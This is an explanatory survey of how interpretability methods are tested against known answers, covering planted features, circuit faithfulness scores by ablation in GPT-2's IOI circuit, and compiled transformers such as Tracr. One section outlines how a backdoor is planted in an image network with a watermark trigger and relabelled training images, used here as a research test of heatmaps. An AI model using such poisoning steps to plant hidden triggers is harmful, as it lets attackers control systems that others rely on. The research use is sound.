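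### Shortcuts that a model has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify real datasets so that a model must use a planted feature to be accurate. They reassign the labels to weaken the link between labels and original inputs, then insert a feature that depends on the new labels. For example, a researcher could assign photographs to two classes by coin flip, then add a red mark to the photographs in one class and a blue mark to those in the other.

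In this example, accuracy puts a lower limit on how often the model uses the mark. Let $u$ be the share of photographs on which changing the mark's colour would change the model's answer. On the others, the model can only be right half the time, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le u + \frac{1-u}{2}$$

A model with 95% accuracy on new photographs must therefore use the mark on at least 90% of them. Researchers can establish this without trusting any explanation method.

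The limit holds only if the labels are unrelated to everything else in the picture. If the original content still predicts the label for some photographs, the model can classify those without using the mark. You also can't tell from high accuracy which part of the mark the model uses. If only one class has a mark, the model can recognise the other class by the mark's absence, which leaves no obvious pixels for a heatmap to highlight.

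Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, attention, and rationales, which are passages of text that a model selects as the basis for its answer. They found several flaws and recommend testing new attribution methods on planted features before relying on them. Zhou told MIT News that the methods often highlighted something other than the feature the model was using.

### Backdoor triggers

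A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present. Attackers plant backdoors to control a system, but Yang and colleagues use them to test heatmaps:

1. Blend a faint watermark into some of the training images, change the labels of those images to a target class, and retrain the network.
2. Add the watermark to a new image, and compute a heatmap for the target class.
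3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean image.
4. Check whether the network still chooses the target class.

If the heatmap highlights the trigger, the network should soon return to its original answer. Yang and colleagues also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that rank among the highest in the heatmap.

Using the clean image solves much of the replacement problem in ordinary deletion tests, because the network was trained on both clean and watermarked images and only mixtures of the two are unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some distribution shift remains but argue that it is small because the trigger is faint.

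The evidence that the network relies on the trigger is that adding it switches the answer to the target class in up to 100% of images. This shows that the whole trigger controls the answer, but not that the network uses all of it. If the trigger covers 100 pixels and the network uses only 20, a correct heatmap may have a trigger recall of just 20%. If either half of the trigger is enough, removing the half that a heatmap finds leaves the answer unchanged, as with $x_1$ OR $x_2$.

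A trigger can also be too fragile to be useful in a test. Yang and colleagues tried a second kind of backdoor, with an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. They left ImageNet out of that experiment because replacing random pixels was enough to break the trigger.

The watermark tests compared nine attribution methods on three datasets. Gradient methods tended to do best, and Grad-CAM and its relatives generally did worse. Methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, were more consistent across datasets. But Yang and colleagues had first found that ignoring the signs of the scores improved the gradient methods' results. They then ranked all the methods on the same datasets, using unsigned scores for the gradient methods and signed scores for the others, so the ranking shows the gradient methods at their best.

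### Logistic regression with its coefficients as the key

The most direct way to know what a model computes is to use one that people can read. OpenXAI includes logistic regression models, which multiply each feature by a coefficient, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability. The table shows how well attributions matched the answer key for one of these models, trained on data on credit applicants.

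| Explanation | Share of top features matching the key | Rank correlation with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.002 |

SHAP seems hardly better than random at finding the top features, but this says more about the key than about SHAP. The key consists of the model's coefficients. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $w_i$ the coefficient of feature $i$, the gradient is

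$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks features exactly as the coefficients do. The gradient would therefore get a perfect score on any logistic regression model.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) shows that SHAP instead scores each feature of a linear model as $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ is its value and $\mu_i$ is its average. A feature with a large coefficient therefore scores zero for an applicant whose value is average. Gradient and gradient times input differed in the same way on the formula for a person's capital.

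The perfect score for integrated gradients is odd because the usual formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which should make the ranking vary from applicant to applicant. OpenXAI's version probably leaves that factor out.

XAI-Bench would rank the two methods in the opposite order. For a linear model with independent features, the exact Shapley values are $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so SHAP would match the answer key almost perfectly and the gradient would not. Both answer keys describe the model correctly. Even when the model is fully specified, researchers must still decide what "important" means, and here that decision determines which method scores better.

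### A network with weights set by hand

AttributionLab applies the same idea to neural networks. (Networks with known circuits do this for explanations of internals.) Zhang and colleagues chose every weight in a network that identifies the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. Its basic building block is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two layers of ReLUs can check whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

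$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

The function $I_{>i}$ gives 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To detect the number 5, the network subtracts $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$, which leaves 1 only when $x$ is 5. A colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the results of three such checks, one for each number, and subtracts 2, so the total is positive only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

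Every pixel in a patch counts equally, and the background counts for nothing. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, while pixels in the other patches lower it. Zhang and colleagues therefore know which pixels matter and in which direction. With $a_j$ for the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ for its true value, they compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

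Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is how fully the attribution covers them. Suppose the first two of four pixels are relevant, so the true values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the attributions are 1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. Precision is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, and recall is 1.2/2, or 0.6. Zhang and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.69 here. A method fails if it scores below 0.5.

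Several methods passed or failed depending on how Zhang and colleagues set them up:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the replacement value was the background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black.
- LIME, which treats groups of neighbouring pixels as single features, passed when a modern segmentation model chose the groups and failed with one of two older algorithms.
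- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got wrong whether they counted for or against the answer.

The result for black may not be a failure of the methods. Zhang and colleagues made some versions of the network respond unpredictably to colours outside the design. In those versions, changing a background pixel to black changes the output, so it is reasonable for a method that replaces pixels with black to credit the background. The answer key is right only if the background colour is the right point of comparison. That is a reasonable assumption for this network, because its designers decided that the background means nothing, but an ordinary photograph has no colour that is meaningless by design.

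### Checking the substitute scores against a known answer

The unpredictable reactions also let researchers test the substitute scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, three scores that need no answer key, and compared each ranking with the true one. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the total attribution of the removed pixels. The table gives the rank correlations with the true ranking.

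| Reaction to unplanned colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The rows differ only in how the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, so they are direct evidence that distribution shift can distort these scores. Insertion is affected most, as Picard and colleagues' measurements of its distance from the training data would suggest. But insertion's correlation is only 0.42 even when the network doesn't react to unfamiliar colours, so it has some other problem too. The effect may be larger or smaller in trained networks, because Zhang and colleagues chose how unfamiliar inputs would affect this one and wired the reactions at random.

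Zhang and colleagues use their network only to rule methods out. They argue that a method that fails in such a simple setting can't be relied on elsewhere, but that passing doesn't guarantee success on another network. The first claim needs some caution, because a method could have trouble with abrupt jumps but work well on smoother functions. The number detector outputs 1 at a brightness level of 5 but 0 at 4 and 6, so an invisible change of one level switches it off. Few trained networks are likely to be that abrupt, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their model doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

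### Changing one word in a sentence

Xie and Al-Moubayed plant the answer by editing the text and leave the language model unchanged. They study GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of 32,768. They train a simple classifier on these features to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, and use SHAP to score how much each feature contributes to the classifier's prediction.

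The scores are tested on pairs of nearly identical texts. One kind of edit deletes the only sentiment word in a sentence. Another adds "it was" and a sentiment word to the end of a sentence that has none. The features whose activations change are the correct answers, and randomly selected other features are the distractors. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a correct feature ranks above a distractor, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

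| Edit | SHAP for the sentence | SHAP averaged over many sentences | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word removed | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |

The removals did affect GPT-2. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs, compared with 70% for insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect, and that attribution methods detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

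The two edits also differ in how far the changed word is from the last token of the text, the only place where the classifier reads the features. An inserted word is always right next to that token, while a deleted word may have been anywhere in the sentence. To separate the effects of direction and position, Xie and Al-Moubayed could run the insertion pairs backwards, treating the longer text as the original and the shorter one as the edit. The equal scores for the two kinds of SHAP are also suspicious. If the average over many sentences does as well as the explanation of the sentence itself, the 0.792 may come from features that respond to almost any text ending in "it was" and an adjective.

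The key records which features respond to the edit, while SHAP scores what the classifier uses. If a feature changed a great deal but had almost no weight in the classifier, a faithful attribution would be close to zero, and scoring against the key would count it as a miss.

### Whether the rankings carry over

Planted tests would be most useful if the methods that do best on them also did best on ordinary tasks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) offers some encouraging evidence for graphs. It scores explanations in two ways on three datasets with known patterns. One score measures agreement with the pattern. The other doesn't use the pattern, and checks whether the explanation is enough to preserve the prediction and whether removing it changes the prediction. The paper reports that the two scores were highly positively correlated, and infers that researchers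 can trust the second where there is no known pattern. But both scores came from the same datasets, so the correlation doesn't show that the rankings hold on natural ones. Faber and colleagues' objection also applies, because the known patterns describe the data.

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) compare a planted task with a natural one more directly. They study methods that score pairs of inputs to show which ones the model combines. For the planted task, they trained small networks to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets until the networks made no mistakes, even on new strings. They argue that a network must learn the grammar to get a perfect score, so each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. For the natural task, they used RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable,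 and assumed that each word should interact most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically.

The score below is the average rank of the expected partner. A score of 1 means the partner always came first, and random scores give about 0.5. "Sampled" means the replacement symbols or words came from a corpus.

| Method | Brackets, zeros | Sentences, zeros | Brackets, sampled | Sentences, sampled |
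|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both inputs | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.938 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 0.746 | 0.923 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.741 | 0.952 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.577 | not tested | not tested |

Sampled replacements clearly beat zeros on brackets, but zeros did better on sentences for all three methods that used both. Jumelet and Zuidema do not report a correlation between the tasks, but the rank correlation calculated from their published scores is −0.55 across the ten combinations of method and replacement value that both tasks include (the table shows seven). Ten related combinations are too few for a reliable estimate, but there is no sign that the bracket task predicts the better choice for sentences. The Shapley interaction index with zeros came last of the ten on brackets and first on sentences, which is evidence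 against ruling out a method because it does poorly in a simple setting.

Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem", and warn against concluding from one mismatch that artificial tasks can never predict results on natural ones. The answer key for the sentence task is also less reliable, because the grammatical links came from an automatic parser and RoBERTa may not rely on them much when it judges sentences. If it doesn't, the methods that did best on the bracket task could still be the most faithful, and they would have scored lower on the sentence task because they correctly showed what RoBERTa relied on instead.

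## Scoring circuits by ablation

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit in an ordinary language model by keeping the components in the circuit, overwriting everything else, and comparing the output with the full model's. If the two outputs are nearly the same, they call the circuit faithful. An insertion test scores a heatmap in much the same way.

### A running example

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI).

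The measure of success was the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

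GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. It also has MLP blocks, layers of neurons that process each position separately. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks alone and proposed a circuit of 26 heads that works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
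3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

The circuit also contains two groups of heads that complicate scoring. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they make the right answer less likely. Backup name movers copy the name only when the ordinary name movers are ablated.

### The faithfulness formula

Let $m$ be the average logit difference over a set of prompts. The usual score is

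$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where "empty" means the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the proposed circuit 2.9. Then $F$ is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what the full model adds.

$F$ can exceed 1. If a researcher left the negative name movers out of the circuit, the logit difference might rise to 4.1, and $F$ would be 3.6/3.0, or 1.2. That circuit would do the task better than the model does, so it would describe the model less accurately. The target is therefore 1 rather than the highest possible score.

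A score of 1 also doesn't establish that the model needs the circuit. For $x_1$ OR $x_2$ with both inputs at 1, a circuit containing only $x_1$ gets $F = 1$, although ablating it changes nothing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a completeness score, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 0 on completeness, while the $x_1$ circuit scores 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a similar score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as removing all the components under study. The backup name movers are a real example of this problem. A circuit without them could do the task alone, yet the model could still name Mary after a researcher removed that circuit.

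### What to write in place of the other components

The formula leaves open how to ablate a component. Researchers use four main options:

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Often far, since a component's output may never be near zero |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of reference inputs | Usually closer, but possibly a value that no input produces |
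| Resample | The component's activation on another input | Each value is a real one, but the combination of values may be new |
| Optimal | A constant learned to keep the output close to the full model's | No limit, since training selects the constant for its effect on the output |

Setting a head's output to zero can remove more than information, because later components may rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces outputs with their averages. They took the averages over sentences with the same structure but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. Averaging over the IOI sentences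 themselves would have kept too much information, because every one of them repeats a name.

Resample ablation avoids artificial values like the centre of the circle in Mueller's two-neuron example, but it may still give later components a mixture of signals from two sentences that never occur together. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, learns its constants by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. This favours the circuit, because the constants can make up for some of what is missing.

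*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored four IOI circuits with three of these ablations. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit, and three automated methods found the others. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, and Edge Pruning trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. The table gives $F$ for each.

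| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resample ablation. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues picked the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits using resample scores on separate prompts, while Wang and colleagues chose theirs using mean ablation. So a comparison of two circuits can depend on whether the test uses the same ablation as the search.

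### How small choices changed the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already examined this sensitivity. They listed six choices that go into an ablation test and found that seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations. Wang and colleagues' original test gave their circuit a score of 87%. (Their formula divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, without subtracting the empty circuit, so the 0.956 in the table isn't directly comparable.) Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and left the circuit the same:

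- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With word positions kept separate, the median was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Treating all word positions alike lowered the score.
- Averaging over more reference sentences raised it.

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. The first result is awkward because the circuit scores higher than the full model in the version of the test that best fits this description.

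A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that calculating percentages first gave a higher score on the real prompts, where a few individual scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with a good average can therefore match the model poorly on many individual prompts.

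They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 expect a name at all. Under mean ablation, the replacement values supply that expectation, and the circuit only has to choose the right name. Both tasks are reasonable to explain, so the variation in scores isn't all measurement error. But a circuit's score is incomplete without its ablation method, just as a deletion score is without its replacement value.

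### Testing the description as well as the components

All these tests leave the activations inside the circuit untouched, so $F$ stays the same if researchers pick the right heads but misdescribe what one of them does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a stricter test that also checks the description.

Suppose we hypothesize that a model outputs "true" if either of its first two inputs is above 3, and that one component checks the first input. In both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the component's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not hurt the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps, and it replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. It makes all of these replacements together, working back from the output through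 the whole network, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Redwood Research used ablation to score explanations of a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, the full explanation recovered 72%, and two less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%. The researchers also tested explanations of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B ... A". The simplest explanation recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by allowing information to flow along more paths, so the test helped them find what the simplest explanation had left out.

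A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that ignores inhibiting components, such as the negative name movers, because removing them improves performance on the prompts being studied. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that he didn't know what such percentages meant. He also reported "mediocre results for IOI" and suggested that few people had adopted the method partly because "it makes your explanations look bad".

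Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran into this problem with models designed to be easy to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

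Even so, Gao and colleagues scored their circuits with mean ablation, because the circuits did not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that should have been equivalent worked on some tasks and failed on others. In early tests, replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with random real ones already hurt a circuit's performance much more than replacing them with averages.

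They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should usually hurt performance, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also checked that ablating the circuit severely damaged the model. They argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than resampling from a paired prompt. For example, in one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the components that copy the name.

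The first argument is weaker for a circuit found by a search. Gao and colleagues' algorithm looked for small sets of nodes that performed well under mean ablation, so it could favour sets that happened to benefit from the averages. Freezing a component at its average can also remove noise that affects the full model. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing.

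The researchers have better evidence for one circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested. The circuit averages a bracket signal over the text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake with nothing ablated. Testing a prediction like this doesn't require choosing replacement values, but understanding each of the three circuits they examined by hand took about a day of a researcher's work.

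### Scores across circuit sizes

A larger circuit usually matches the model more closely, and the entire model gets $F = 1$ by definition. Comparing discovery methods at one size can therefore favour whichever method works best at that size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain the internals of language models, computes $F$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. It also fixes the alternative prompt that supplies the replacement activations for each test item, which removes one choice that Miller and colleagues had varied.

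If $F(k)$ is the score of a circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two summaries are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and the best value is 0.

For example, suppose two methods both start at 0 and reach $F = 1$ with a quarter of the connections. As the circuits grow, the first method stays at 1. The second climbs to 1.4 at half the connections, because it adds negative components last, then falls back to 1. With straight lines between these points, the results are:

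| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Rises to 1.4 | 1.025 | 0.275 |

The second method scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. CPR rewards finding components that help with the task, so leaving out the negative name movers improves the score. For a high rating on CMD, a method must find every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid and recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm. They found that earlier studies had often mixed the two, for instance by searching for components with any effect and then scoring them by performance.

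Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Half the range of $k$ lies above 50% of the connections, and circuits with less than 1% of the connections cover only about a hundredth of the range. *Slaying the Hydra* gives small circuits more weight for this reason. Mueller and colleagues also note that the best possible CPR and CMD for an ordinary model are unknown. They therefore score the connections directly for InterpBench, a model trained to contain a known circuit.

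### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

$F$ and both summaries use averages, and GPT-2 gets nearly every IOI prompt right. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They used mean ablation and the same four circuits.

| Circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
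|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When GPT-2 gives the wrong answer, these circuits mostly give the right one, so they match fewer of its errors than a coin toss between the two names, which would match half. The overall rate of agreement would not show this, because GPT-2 made only 884 errors on the 100,000 test prompts. A rule that always named the right person would agree with GPT-2 99.1% of the time, and Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees with it about 98.8% of the time.

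All three automated methods compare the circuit's output probabilities with the model's, not with the correct answers, even on prompts where the model is wrong. Errors are rare in the search data, but that only partly explains why circuits agree with the model less often on errors than on correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

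Errors might also be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close choices, which a small change in the logits can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. Every IOI circuit still reproduced errors less often, but on some other tasks the gap shrank or disappeared. On one set of science questions, a small circuit for the language model Llama reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close correct answers. On a task about Python documentation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%). The results are therefore strong evidence that circuits for the IOI task miss errors, but weaker evidence that circuits in general do.

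To find out what was missing, they searched among 3,574 candidate additions to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Each candidate was one attention head at one position, such as the repeated name or the end of the sentence. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised lost agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 additions, which they tested on 26,000 new prompts containing 225 errors.

Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit agreed with the model on 137 more prompts that the model got wrong and 106 fewer that it got right, so a single overall score would hardly have changed. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. So adding almost any heads would produce some of the improvement, but most of it depended on choosing the right ones.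 Making the original circuit more likely to name the wrong person raised agreement on errors to only 20.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also traced how some of the mistakes arise. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, the added heads carry information about the object to the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Replacing that information with its value for "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 recovered cases. The object shouldn't affect who receives it, so the three-step algorithm gives no reason to include this influence in a circuit built around it.

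The omission counts little against the original circuit if the claim is only that these heads can perform the task, because the additions concern fewer than 1% of prompts. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the circuit to diagnose failures, which they can't do if the failures vanish when the rest of the model is ablated. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing the model's errors as necessary for explaining its behaviour but not enough to establish the mechanism, since a circuit could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

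### Circuits that any task would produce

A circuit can also score well because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five language models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to select the most important 10% of the model's components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). Each task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of that task's examples.

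These circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 88.6% of the components selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With another attribution method, RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Other tasks' circuits are a harder control than random components. On most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, so a random control wouldn't have revealed the lack of specificity.

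The pattern reversed for individual neurons compared with whole components. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, but the median consistency was only 3.9%. For example, the neurons that mattered for one addition problem were mostly different from those that mattered for the next.

The discovery method affected which components a circuit contained more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

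Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because their units are large. EAP-IG circuits for the Gemma 2 models were more than 93% MLP blocks. The smallest of these models has only 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, so at that proportion a circuit of around 20 components must include most of them, and any two tasks' circuits will overlap heavily. The result doesn't carry over directly to Wang and colleagues' circuit, which contains only attention heads at particular positions and leaves every MLP block in place. For circuits that include whole MLP blocks, a researcher would need to compare the damage with that from other tasks' circuits before attributing the result to the task.

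## Building networks whose circuits are known

Wang and colleagues left GPT-2's MLP blocks out of their IOI circuit. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the output of the model's first MLP block with its output on another prompt, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time. Some other components outside the circuit also had larger effects than some components inside it. The circuit may be incomplete, or those components may perform general functions that many tasks need. The true circuit is unknown, so researchers can't check which explanation is right. Some therefore build transformers around a circuit they choose in advance.

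### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. This one calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
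prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not. Tracr turns this line into an MLP layer. The second line selects, for every position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr turns these two lines into one attention head, because attention heads compute weighted averages across positions. On the text "x a c x", the network computes:

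| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At position 3, for example, the head gives a weight of one third to each of the first three tokens and averages 1, 0 and 0.

Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position. Here the list has 14 numbers, of which twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The network uses those last two slots for nothing else. A researcher therefore knows what every component does and where the network stores every variable.

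Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, which is rare after ordinary training, so a discovery method could do well on compiled networks just by looking for components with nonzero weights. Trained networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, whereas each variable in a compiled network has its own dimensions. RASP also can't express some of what language models do. For example, it has no operation for raising or lowering the probability of a name, as the heads in the IOI circuit do.

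Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". Failure on these networks can also be misleading, since a method might rely on properties that only trained networks have.

They tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original network had a separate slot for each position a number might move to, while the compressed one seems to have learned to store the position as a single number. Training made the network more natural, but the known circuit no longer described it exactly.

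### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) starts with an ordinary trainable network and pushes it to work like a chosen program. A researcher assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network, then repeats three steps:

1. Run the program and the network on one input, called the source, and record the variable's value and the component's activation.
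2. Run both on another input, called the base, but overwrite the variable and the component with the recorded values.
3. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the program's.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the method and illustrate why correct answers are not enough. Their example is a small network for $x_1$ AND $x_2$ with two components:

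$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. The program has one variable for each input, and the researchers assign these variables to $h_1$ and $h_2$.

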